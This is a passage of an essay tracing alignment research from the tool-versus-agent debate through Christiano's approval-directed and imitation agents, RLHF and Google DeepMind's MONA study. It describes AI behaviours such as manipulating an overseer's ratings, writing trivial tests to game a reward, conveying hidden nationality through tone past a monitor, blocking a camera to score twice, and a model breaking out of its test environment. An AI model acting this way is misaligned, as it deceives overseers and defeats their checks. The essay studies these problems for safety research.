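Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to argue against a single "predictive algorithm". Calculating what any sequence of moves will do is easy, but people needed about 30 years of research to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. No human brain finds such solutions unaided. People succeeded by studying the structure of the puzzle and then writing a program that works quite differently from their own thinking. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine that plans better than humanity must be able to do original research and write its own code, and that running the brain's method on faster hardware would not be enough.

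I find this convincing as a description of what a strong planner has to do, but less convincing as an objection to general predictors. Language models write programs to solve problems they can't solve directly. But they learned to program largely by predicting text and code that people wrote, so one general training method achieved more than Yudkowsky's argument suggests.

Explaining the plan is hard too. If the chess program Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a search tree with billions of branches. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cancer drug, people may be unable to check the claim. Designers might ask the program to make sure that users understand its plans. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that nothing can be done and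 death is near. The patient believes it and commits suicide, so the disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction came true. A program that scores its reports by how accurate the user's beliefs end up could rate this answer very highly. If it instead scored them by how well things turn out, it could rate a useful falsehood highly.

This flaw appears when something selects the wording for its effect on the reader. Karnofsky's program doesn't have it, because the program chooses a plan first and then displays it in a fixed way. Yudkowsky argued that designers would be tempted to add a step that selects the wording, since a fixed display can't make a complicated plan clear. RLHF comes fairly close to such a step, because it makes a model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. The example therefore seems more relevant to current assistants than to Karnofsky's program.

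Yudkowsky also denied that switching to tools would make the institute's work useless. People building either a tool or an agent would need, for instance, a model of the world and a way to locate the user in it. He compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that an expert in selling oranges could not help a company that sells bananas. Even deciding to build a tool would require specialists who could say what is gained by having plans pass through a person. He admitted that he had made little progress on stating that gain precisely.

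Yudkowsky defended the institute against the charge that it had been negligent in not discussing tools. He listed people to whom the idea had not seemed obvious, including the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, the mathematician I. J. Good, and the novelists Vernor Vinge and Isaac Asimov. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge people with AI, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted machines that value a certain kind of complexity in what they perceive. The leading AI textbook had three and a half pages on AI risk and friendly AI but did not propose tools. This is a reasonable defence against the charge, but it has little bearing on whether tools are a good idea.

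Yudkowsky's examples from ordinary software are a stronger objection to Karnofsky's argument. A computer reallocates its memory without asking the user, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Karnofsky had noticed the programs that display information to people, but Yudkowsky thought he had missed most of the others because nobody sees them work.

### The AIXI exchange

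In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise by using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations, gives more weight to shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, so Karnofsky supposed that someone had found an efficient approximation.

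Karnofsky's tool version would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, using fixed procedures. It would contain no code for carrying out the policy. People would inspect the policy and adjust the utility function until the result looked safe, and then implement it by other means. After enough successes, they could automate more of the process. He believed that experiments like this would be a better route to safety than theory written before any AGI existed.

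Yudkowsky replied that the printing step would fail. The programs inside AIXI can represent the world in any way, as long as they predict the next piece of sensory data. One might use atoms and another something no person would recognise. They need not contain anything that corresponds to "school" or "boiler", so a fixed procedure would have nothing readable to print. AIXI's goal also concerns its sensory data, and nobody knew how to point it at things in the outside world. He gave a toy version of this unsolved problem, set in Life, a very simple simulated universe. The task is to define a system that tries to create gliders, which are small moving patterns, without fixing in advance how the system represents its universe.

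Answering questions about a plan's effects raises the problem of human values again. A plan to free up computer storage might work by overwriting everyone's music. If the program answering the questions has no information that people value music, its answer may omit the overwriting. A program that tries to list every physical effect will never finish.

Karnofsky answered that he had chosen AIXI only because it was precise. He said that Google Maps also has limited inputs and calculates in ways he could not follow, but that he could still see from its map what it predicted and roughly why. He added that developers had solved such problems many times by building something, looking at the results and improving it. Yudkowsky called this argument "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its favourite set of past cases and can always find another. He also doubted that interfaces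 could explain so much. His example was the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and finding out why it recommended a film would be much harder than reading a map. He expected that keeping parts of an AI understandable might account for 30% of the total difficulty in his own plans.

In the last reply of the exchange, Karnofsky accepted that AGI might need a different approach from ordinary software, but he did not see why that meant proving a system safe before running it. He guessed that the Netflix team had good ways of seeing why their program made its recommendations, and he asked for examples of developers who had tried to build a tool and failed.

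Language models turned out to be about as hard to interpret as Yudkowsky feared, and companies built them by trial and error anyway. This shows that Karnofsky was right about how developers would work, but not that trial and error will stay safe as the systems become more capable, which was the question he and Yudkowsky cared about.

### Gwern's case for agents

A July 2014 post, *Tools want to become agents*, argued that tools would not stay tools. If someone asks a tool for the best plan given their resources, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing they own. The best plan may therefore be to let the tool act. The tool can recommend this openly, without deceiving anyone.

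The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made a much longer case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, published in 2016 and revised since. The essay argues that agents will outcompete tools economically and be more intelligent.

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest step limits how much a process gains from speeding up the others. If a person takes up a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. A trading firm whose human supervisor accounts for half of the delay can therefore at most double its speed. People can also make the results worse. Gwern reports that by about 2007, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided chess games between human-program teams. And customers mostly don't want advice. A driver uses Google Maps to reach a destination, and would rather not drive at all.

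This pressure varies a lot from task to task. If a chemist spends a week reviewing a drug candidate before a trial that takes years, removing the chemist barely shortens the process. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents. I expect the argument to work best for quick, frequent tasks where mistakes do little harm.

The technical argument is that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a liquid turns cloudy, on a scale of 1,000 steps. It needs on the order of 1,000 randomly chosen tests to locate the exact step, but only about 10 if it picks each test itself, because it can halve the remaining range every time. In general, the number of tests needed to reach a target error ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Gwern's best-known example is DeepMind's Go program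 AlphaGo, which first reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. Even then, the proof applies only to the best possible systems, not to the ones developers can afford to train.

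A bigger difficulty is that Gwern counts so much as an action, including a neural network focusing on one part of its input or computing for longer on a hard question. Such a network makes choices, but agents were worrying because they choose actions for their effect on the outside world, which this network doesn't do. Much of his evidence therefore shows that choice helps learning, not that an intelligent system has to pursue goals in the world.

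Language models also fit poorly with the claim that tools will be less intelligent, because they first gained their broad ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, before reinforcement learning. Gwern drew a different lesson from them. He had thought the possibility that a tool might contain dangerous planning of its own was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents just by predicting text.

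Two of Gwern's examples concern real products. YouTube had a system that predicted the next video a user would watch, and replaced it with one that used reinforcement learning to take later effects into account. The new system's lead developer called it the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said that it could lead users "toward a different state". The other example is Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool. Drivers who follow its routes change the traffic, and Google constantly tests versions of the product to increase its use. The code that ranks routes may be as harmless as Karnofsky thought, but people always use it as part of a larger system that includes the company and the drivers. Gwern suggests that this larger system is a "secret agent" that maximises website traffic and advertising revenue.

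### From chat systems to agents

By then Karnofsky had largely given up his objection. On 6 September he published a summary of his new views, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), and he gave his reasons in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that experts ignored the institute because they knew of a strong argument against it, and his best guess was that the argument involved the distinction between tools and agents. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, he saw no AI researcher respond with that argument, so he began to doubt that the distinction mattered much.

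His other reason was that he had learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and about reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning might make it much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool, and both methods made it very hard to see why a system did what it did. He still thought tools had some potential. He later joined Anthropic, where, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he works on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and other preparations for highly advanced AI.

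For a while events seemed to favour his earlier view. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, displayed text and left the user to decide what to do with it. In April 2023, West's *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* asked readers who had been right. JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because the new systems were far more general than the tool camp had expected and yet "extremely non-agentic". Oliver Habryka disagreed that they were non-agentic, since they predict humans, and humans are agents. Daniel Kokotajlo thought developers were on course to build the agents that MIRI had worried about. He said he would count himself very wrong if, in five years, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people, and nobody had coordinated to prevent more agentic systems.

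*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* drew a separate set of comments on LessWrong. One reader credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI but expected Gwern to be proved right in the end. Another discussed a story MIRI had used, in which a magic broom floods a room because its instructions were only to fill a cauldron. The reader thought a robot controlled by a language model would fill the cauldron and stop. This bears on the first of Yudkowsky's four components. Working out what a user means had looked like a major unsolved problem in 2012, but by 2023 a model trained mainly to predict text could do it fairly well. Karnofsky's assumption of a human-quality function for reading requests no longer looks like magic, although understanding a request does not guarantee that a system will follow it.

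The shift to agents came well before Kokotajlo's deadline. In 2025 OpenAI released agents that could operate a web browser, first Operator and then ChatGPT agent, to paying subscribers. Fortune's article "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse..." reports that in December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. It says Dots can act on their own initiative to browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that the user connects. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same commercial explanation as Gwern, that companies build agents because users want them. It adds that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and mentions an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

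The usual way to build such an agent is close to Tallinn's master program. A surrounding program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and repeats. Karnofsky was right that developers could separate choosing an action from carrying it out. When the model drafts an email, the surrounding program can hold it for approval or send it at once, often depending only on a setting. He had expected this separation to keep people in control, but it also made agents easy to build once companies had a good enough model.

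## Approval-directed agents: choosing what a person would rate highly

Karnofsky wanted a person to review a machine's plans before anyone acted on them. Christiano tried to build the person's judgement into how the machine chose its actions, so that it could act without waiting for an answer. His first attempt, in 2012, still relied on a utility function. In December 2014 he proposed an approach without one, and in June 2017 he was first author of the paper that led to RLHF.

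### A goal defined by long reflection

Bostrom's term "indirect normativity" means describing what is good by describing how to find out what is good. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a description precise enough for a machine to pursue. As a later Arbital post, *Indirect decision theory*, summarises it, the utility U(w) of a possible world w is how good Christiano would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection, and the AI takes the action with the highest expected U.

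A LessWrong discussion of the 2012 proposal, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, explains how it would work. The definition starts from brain scans of a real person and specifies an enormous search for a model that explains them. It then places this simulated person in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power, where they can think for as long as they like and create colleagues to help. The process finally outputs a number, which the AI tries to maximise. Nobody has to run the process, because the AI only has to reason about what it would probably output, much as people can be confident without running it that it would not favour torture.

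One commenter doubted that the AI could follow even this easy reasoning. Suppose the definition contained a cryptographic hash of the brain scans, a short code from which nobody can recover the scans in practice. The definition would still pick out the same person, and people would still know that the person opposes torture, but an AI with only the formal definition could not work that out. Others feared that the AI would seize vast computing power to learn what its goal was, before it knew it should spare the people in its way. The reflection might also go wrong. Christiano noted that a person with infinitely powerful computers would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation, and that this would change his own views about how much hypothetical people matter.

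Christiano thought the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it adequate. In the 2014 post *Approval-directed agents*, he explained why he wanted something more practical. An overseer who judges outcomes must, at least in principle, be able to evaluate the entire future of the universe, which is far more than is needed for a machine that schedules deliveries.

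### Rating actions instead of outcomes

For each action a it could take, an approval-directed agent estimates the rating R(a) that its overseer would give after considering the action at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[R(a)], whereas the courier program from the background section maximises expected utility. An approval-directed version of that program would leave the traffic lights alone because it would expect the depot manager to give tampering with them a low rating.

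This makes the agent somewhat less capable. If the best move in a chess game looks like a blunder to the overseer even after long thought, the agent will not play it. As Christiano put it, the agent makes a decision only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the agent's performance.

Christiano still expected such agents to be useful, because the rating is hypothetical. Karnofsky's head teacher has to read every plan for the school's heating, but an approval-directed agent only needs to predict what the head teacher would say. One person can therefore oversee many agents while, in Christiano's example, relaxing on the beach. The imagined overseer can also have advantages that the real one lacks, such as several hours to consider a decision the agent must make in a second, a staff of assistants, or the benefit of hindsight. And the overseer can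 rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next, instead of which move it should make. A program that makes billions of such choices, each of which a careful person would endorse, might play far better than that person.

### Three ways to predict a rating

Christiano did not know what advanced AI would look like, so he supposed that a black box did the hard part and asked what code to write around it. He started with the most convenient kind of box.

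A natural-language system is a box that assigns a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The surrounding program queries it for the rating, from 0 to 1, that the overseer would give an action if they understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. It repeats the query for every available action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. The programmer can get a wiser overseer just by describing one in the query.

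A mathematics module assigns probabilities only to perfectly precise statements, such as that a certain algorithm returns a certain output. The overseer's considered approval therefore has to be defined mathematically, as the 2012 work had tried to do. Christiano was hesitant about these definitions but found it promising that the problem was approachable at all in such an extreme case.

One version uses a learner that takes labelled examples of a function and predicts its value for new inputs. At each step, the agent predicts a rating for every available action, takes the action with the highest predicted rating and records its next sensor readings. The overseer can rate any action at any time, including actions the agent did not take. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and would not have used it where the stakes were high.

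He called the natural-language system the easy case, and it resembles a language model. A language model predicts what people write rather than what is true, but that matters less than usual here because the question is about what a person would say. A more serious gap is that the overseer has thought for hours. Human writing contains many quick opinions but few judgments of everyday actions that the writer spent hours considering, so a model trained on it has less to learn from.

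Christiano expected real systems to fall between the easy case and the mathematical one, with machines sharing some human concepts but not all. He did not suggest that a natural-language system would arrive first, or that it would learn from predicting text. In a note he later added to the post, he said he now thought people could aim at systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. He thought the box that learned from examples was the closest of the three to this. Developers later combined that approach with the easy case. Pretraining gives a model many human concepts, and examples of human judgement then shape how it answers.

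### Could the agent manipulate its overseer?

Christiano claimed that the agent that learns from examples would not try to manipulate the overseer's ratings, unlike AIXI, the ideal agent from the tool AI dispute. A reader disagreed, asking why the agent wouldn't get a high rating by presenting an argument that changed the overseer's values and made them approve of everything it did, if it found one.

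Christiano's answer depends on which ratings the agent compares. Suppose they are as follows.

| Action | Rating from the overseer as they are now | Rating from the overseer after manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Manipulate | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A reward-seeking agent expects a reward of 0.8 if it does nothing and 1.0 if it manipulates the overseer, so it manipulates. An approval-directed agent first estimates how likely the overseer is to end up manipulated, then uses that same probability to evaluate both actions. Suppose the probability is 10%, and the overseer would rate doing nothing 0.8 and manipulating 0.1 if not manipulated, or 0.1 and 1.0 if manipulated. Doing nothing then has an expected rating of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and manipulating has 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.19, so the agent does nothing.

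The protection is incomplete. With these ratings, an agent that thinks manipulation is more than about 44% likely will choose to manipulate, so its expectation can be self-fulfilling. Christiano accepted this and relied more on keeping each action too small to amount to a takeover, and on asking how the overseer would rate an action if the agent had not taken it.

### The bridge

The overseer also needs a sensible way to rate. Christiano gives the example of an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent assigns a 1% chance to the bridge collapsing and believes the overseer knows for certain whether it will.

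Suppose the overseer always gives 1 to the action that is in fact best and 0 to the others. Crossing gets 1 if the bridge is sound, and staying gets 1 if it isn't. The agent's expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying, so it crosses, although almost any sensible person would wait for an inspection. The agent chooses this way because the ratings treat a fatal crossing and a needless delay as equally bad.

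One remedy is to scale the ratings to the stakes. Suppose a safe crossing gets 1, staying gets 0.999 because the delay is a small nuisance, and driving onto a collapsing bridge gets 0. Crossing now has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, which is less than 0.999, so the agent stays. It would cross only if it thought the chance of collapse was below 0.1%.

The other remedy is to judge the decision by what the agent knew. Even if the bridge is sound, the overseer rates crossing it highly only if the agent knew it was safe. Christiano thought overseers should probably use both methods, and that both would be easier if the overseers understood what the agent was thinking.

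In this example, ratings scaled to outcomes contain much the same information as a utility function, though they cover only what could happen at one bridge. Approval direction therefore still requires the overseer to weigh consequences, one decision at a time, and the agent copies the result.

### Small mistakes and second chances

Christiano's main argument for approval direction was that it should "fail gracefully". If designers give a goal-directed agent a slightly wrong goal, the agent has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction, since correction would keep it from reaching that goal. If an apathetic overseer rates an approval-directed agent's actions carelessly, the agent would behave carelessly too, and people would soon notice. It would hide the problem only if the overseer approved of hiding it.

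He also argued that approval direction avoids "lock-in", meaning early design choices that nobody can later undo. A goal-directed machine might keep a bad goal forever, or a bad way of handling probabilities or infinite quantities. An approval-directed agent would look for such flaws and fix them if its overseer approved, and it could replace the overseer with a better-informed one. The overseer can also approve or reject changes to how the agent makes decisions, including whether it stays approval-directed.

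Both arguments seem right about honest mistakes that people can see, but they are weaker when the overseer gives a high rating to something they have misunderstood. An agent that searches through many actions for the highest rating is likely to find these errors, because an overrated action scores higher than a good one. Such errors can also undermine the correction process, since an overseer who approves a bad successor may lose the chance to reverse the decision.

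Christiano had seen the problem and proposed using approval to guide the agent's internal decisions as well. Such an agent would not search for errors in the ratings, because the overseer would not approve of that search. The proposal depends on whether anyone can build such an agent.

### Goals inside the predictor

Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that a machine needs goals just to think, and Christiano considered a similar worry. To predict ratings well, the agent has to choose which calculations to do. If it chooses them because they improve its predictions, it still has an internal goal.

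Christiano proposed that approval could also guide the agent's choices about which calculations to do. The agent would do a calculation because the overseer would rate the decision to do it highly. If the overseer is consistent, steps they approve of should together produce behaviour they approve of. Approval can't guide every step, though, because predicting approval itself requires moving data around in memory, and at that level the program just follows its instructions. Christiano pointed out that goal-directed programs also copy numbers without first evaluating whether doing so serves their goals.

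Christiano wanted designers to build the machine with no goal-seeker inside it, which assumes that they can choose how it thinks. Cohen and Hutter, and Bengio and colleagues, later asked instead what an inner goal-seeker would believe, or how likely training is to produce one.

Christiano recognised that some methods do not allow this, such as a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and keeps whichever perform best. Data about approval would be scarce, designers would have no control over how the winner works inside, and an agent that earned approval in tests might not seek it elsewhere. Evolution similarly selected people for reproducing, yet they do not reliably try to reproduce as much as possible. In 2014 Christiano thought this kind of search unlikely to produce advanced AI. He had also concluded that it probably could not yield approval-directed agents, but he later withdrew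 that conclusion and made it his main priority to either solve this case or find the exact obstacle.

Language models are trained by gradient descent, which produces networks whose inner workings developers only partly understand. Christiano had hoped to avoid something close to this method. He had named three concerns for further research: whether approval-directed agents would be useful without an extremely powerful overseer, whether examples could define approval, and whether goals would arise inside the agents. He thought the last was probably the most important, but experiments have since made more progress on the first two.

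### From approval to RLHF

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a neural network could be trained with examples of human judgement on tasks for which nobody had written a reward. Its six authors, from OpenAI and DeepMind, included Shane Legg, who had described a passive oracle in 2008, and Dario Amodei, who had joined Karnofsky's phone call with Tallinn in 2011.

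Their method runs three processes at once:

1. A program acts in a simulated world, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to get more predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, or that they are equal or impossible to compare.
3. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to match the person's choices.

The predictor assigns a reward to each moment and adds up the rewards in each clip. It then turns the difference between the two totals into a predicted preference, using the same formula as the reward model in the background section. The 2017 version also included a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

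On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. People judged less than 1% of what the program did, and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but nobody could demonstrate one with the robot's body, and it isn't clear how to write a reward for it.

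RLHF kept Christiano's idea of using a predictor in place of the overseer. A person judges a small sample, and the predictor supplies the remaining judgements. RLHF dropped most of the other features of the 2014 proposal. People spent a few seconds on each judgement instead of hours, and approval did not guide the program's internal decisions. The program also maximised the sum of predicted rewards over time, so it could take an action that rated badly now if that led to better ratings later. An approval-directed agent would do that only if the overseer understood the reason for it.

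Comparisons also bring back the problem with the bridge, because they show how often one answer is better but not by how much. Suppose raters know whether each bridge is sound and choose between the written answers "cross" and "wait", while the reward model is given only the answers. If 99% of the bridges are sound, raters prefer "cross" 99% of the time. The formula then gives "cross" a lead of about 4.6 points, the natural logarithm of 99, no matter how many people die on the unsound bridges.

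The paper gives some evidence about graceful failure. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept repeating the same volley. This fits the prediction that failures would be silly and easy to notice, although a program that can only move a paddle has no way to fail more seriously.

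It is unclear how much the 2014 post influenced RLHF. The paper does not cite it, and presents the method as a larger version of earlier work on learning from preferences, especially by Riad Akrour and colleagues. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked Christiano about the origin of RLHF. Christiano said that it was very simple and that people would probably have developed it anyway. He thought his work had mostly made it happen sooner.

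### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) directly tested something like the 2014 rule just over ten years after the post. Their paper, *MONA*, cites approval-directed agents as a similar idea that they made testable. The team at Google DeepMind designed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designers would not want. A multi-step hack might involve first disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence.

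Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give this score without waiting to see the action's results. The program can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

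Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Two of the tasks involved a language model, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In these, each attempt had two steps, and both methods used the same rewards.

In the first task, the program wrote ten tests for a piece of software and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered, so a program could cheat by writing correct but trivial tests. The program given ordinary training did this and earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on good tests it had never seen. The program trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better code. The pattern appeared across ten training runs per method.

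In the second task, the program had to rewrite a loan application as a summary that left out the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only that summary. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the program scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor, because the tone of its summaries conveyed the nationality. For a Welsh teacher earning $61,468 a year and spending $61,113, one summary included the favourable comment that her debt was low compared with her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. The MONA program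 scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

The third task was a small grid world with two boxes and a hole. The program got one point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera was supposed to end the game when the first box went in, but the program could block the camera with a box and then score twice. The MONA program pushed in one box and stopped. Programs with longer planning horizons learned to block the camera, because the second point easily outweighed the penalty for the extra steps.

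Since MONA had no extra information in the language-model tasks, the difference there must come from how training assigned credit. This is good evidence that short-sighted training can block a hack the overseer cannot see. It is weaker evidence of how often such hacks would arise, because the researchers built the tasks to invite them. In the coding task they even told the model to be a bad programmer, so that it would have something left to learn. The loan task also does not show that the monitor caused the model to hide nationality, because the model still hid it in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

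The benefit is easily lost. In a further experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision after each summary, and used the result as the approval score. The program again learned to signal nationality through tone, this time to the frozen copy. Approval protects against such plans only if it reflects whether an action seems sensible in advance, so a developer who checks approval against results may reintroduce the problem.

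MONA's drawbacks are close to the ones Christiano predicted. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They think a MONA system could still surpass people, since evaluating a plan is easier than thinking of one. They did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes developers could still find and correct.

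RLHF for chatbots is already fairly close to MONA in one respect. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post, explains that people typically rate single responses, so training does not reward a chatbot for setting up a trick several turns ahead. But MONA does nothing to prevent a program from misleading its overseer in one step, for instance by flattering them in its next reply.

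## Act-based agents: imitating a person and scaling past the person

An approval-directed agent searches for the action its overseer would rate highest, so it may find one that only looks good. In 2015 Christiano wrote about a system that predicts what its user would do in its place and does that, rather than searching for high ratings. He called it a "copycat" in *Against mimicry*, a post on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which had a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

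A copycat is appealing because it never does anything its user wouldn't do. It will not plot to take over the world unless the user would in its position. Christiano thought this ruled out most catastrophes in a way that was unusually easy to understand.

Christiano considered some obvious difficulties manageable. A person is never in a machine's position, but one can imagine the person operating the machine by remote control. With a crane, for example, the operator and the program both produce lever movements. If the operator sees things that the crane's sensors miss, the program predicts the operator's movements as well as it can from the sensor readings. Christiano answered the objection that predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve a problem by saying that a predictor can use any method that helps, including a planning algorithm if the person is likely to follow a plan. The system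 could therefore contain a planner, and MIRI researchers later asked what that planner might do.

In *How common is imitation?* (2016), Christiano argued that imitation was already a dominant way to train AI. Object-recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning and game-playing programs, which seemed especially important to people who worked on safety. He thought imitation might stop working as developers scaled it up, so that they would replace or supplement it, but he did not expect it to become dangerous. Language model developers did later add reinforcement learning. But each of his examples copies people doing one narrow task, and he did not mention that a model could learn from human writing in general by predicting it.

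### When the machine cannot do what the person does

*Against mimicry* is mostly about a flaw in mimicry that Christiano considered serious. Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about three seconds in 95% of attempts, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the same way as the person.

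By several natural definitions, the best imitation is then for the robot to fail every time. A robot that always fails does the same thing as the person in 5% of attempts, while one that always stacks slowly never does. A judge who watches one attempt, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, can always identify the slow stacker. If the robot always fails, the judge is right only 97.5% of the time, because the person's failures look the same. The logarithmic penalty also favors failing, since any probability the robot gives to slow stacking, which the person never does, leaves less for failing.

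The trainer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully. The person never does this, so the trainer does not want a system that does only what the person would do. If a system can't copy the person exactly, its behaviour depends on how it approximates the person. Language models may have a version of this problem. A weak model that can't recall the source of a claim can still produce something that looks like a reference, and people who write references rarely say that they have forgotten one.

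Christiano thought falling back on maximisation was sensible, for instance by having raters score how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. But the agent would then be searching for high ratings again, so he first tried to fix imitation.

### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

His solution, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, was for the person to act in ways the machine can copy. He thought approval suited weak systems, which are unlikely to fool their overseer, and imitation suited very strong ones, which can copy a person well. Real systems would be strong in some respects and weak in others, so one might be able to manipulate a person it could not imitate.

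The proposal is set up as a game. Hugh is a human, Arthur is a program learning a task, and Eva is a second program that tries to tell their work apart. Suppose the task is to explain how vaccines work.

1. Hugh writes an explanation. He must always do the task properly, but within that limit he tries to make Eva mistake his work for Arthur's.
2. Arthur produces an explanation. Its training rewards it only for making Eva attribute the text to Hugh.
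3. Eva receives the texts and guesses who wrote which. Its training rewards correct guesses.
4. The three repeat this until one of them is stuck.

If Hugh likes elaborate metaphors that Arthur can't manage, Eva will learn to recognise Hugh by them. Hugh then writes plainly instead, which brings the task closer to what Arthur can do. Christiano assumed that Eva can learn to distinguish success from failure. Since Hugh always succeeds, Arthur can fool Eva reliably only by succeeding too.

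Christiano said that Arthur can learn whatever lies in the "intersection" of its abilities and Hugh's, which may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, their intersection can't move. To define the intersection, he divided the successful ways of doing a task into a set H, which Eva attributes to Hugh, and a set A, which Eva attributes to Arthur. The intersection can do the task unless Eva can learn to divide them so that Hugh can't learn any method in A and Arthur can't learn any method in H.

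The training does not reward Arthur or Eva for what happens in the outside world. Only Hugh chooses how to achieve the task, so Christiano thought a carefully engineered catastrophe was much less likely. Eva also provides a check, because a catastrophic action would distinguish Arthur from Hugh, who would hardly ever take one. This check works only if Eva can recognise the action as catastrophic.

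The game builds on generative adversarial networks, a method that Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and others had introduced in 2014. One network produces, say, pictures of faces, while a second tries to tell them apart from real photographs. Unlike the photographs, which are fixed, Hugh can change his behavior to make imitating him easier.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the game to a method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. Their expert demonstrator corresponds to Hugh, their reinforcement learning algorithm to Arthur, and their support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups, to Eva. In each round, the support vector machine separates the expert from every strategy the learner has tried so far, and the learner then looks for a strategy on the expert's side of the boundary. If Eva responded only to the latest strategy, the two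 programs could end up repeating the same cycle of responses.

Abbeel and Ng called the boundary between the expert's behaviour and the learner's a reward function, which is a weighted sum of measurable features of the behaviour. They assumed that the learner could do as well as the expert on any such reward, so it would always end up on the expert's side. Christiano was more interested in cases where the learner can't match the expert.

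One of Christiano's examples is a video game in which the expert sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. Eva may adopt the rule that any player who collects a star is human. A learner trained against this rule will keep chasing stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the expert's score in other ways. In Christiano's version, the expert inspects the rule, stops collecting stars and keeps scoring by other means. Eva then has to find another difference.

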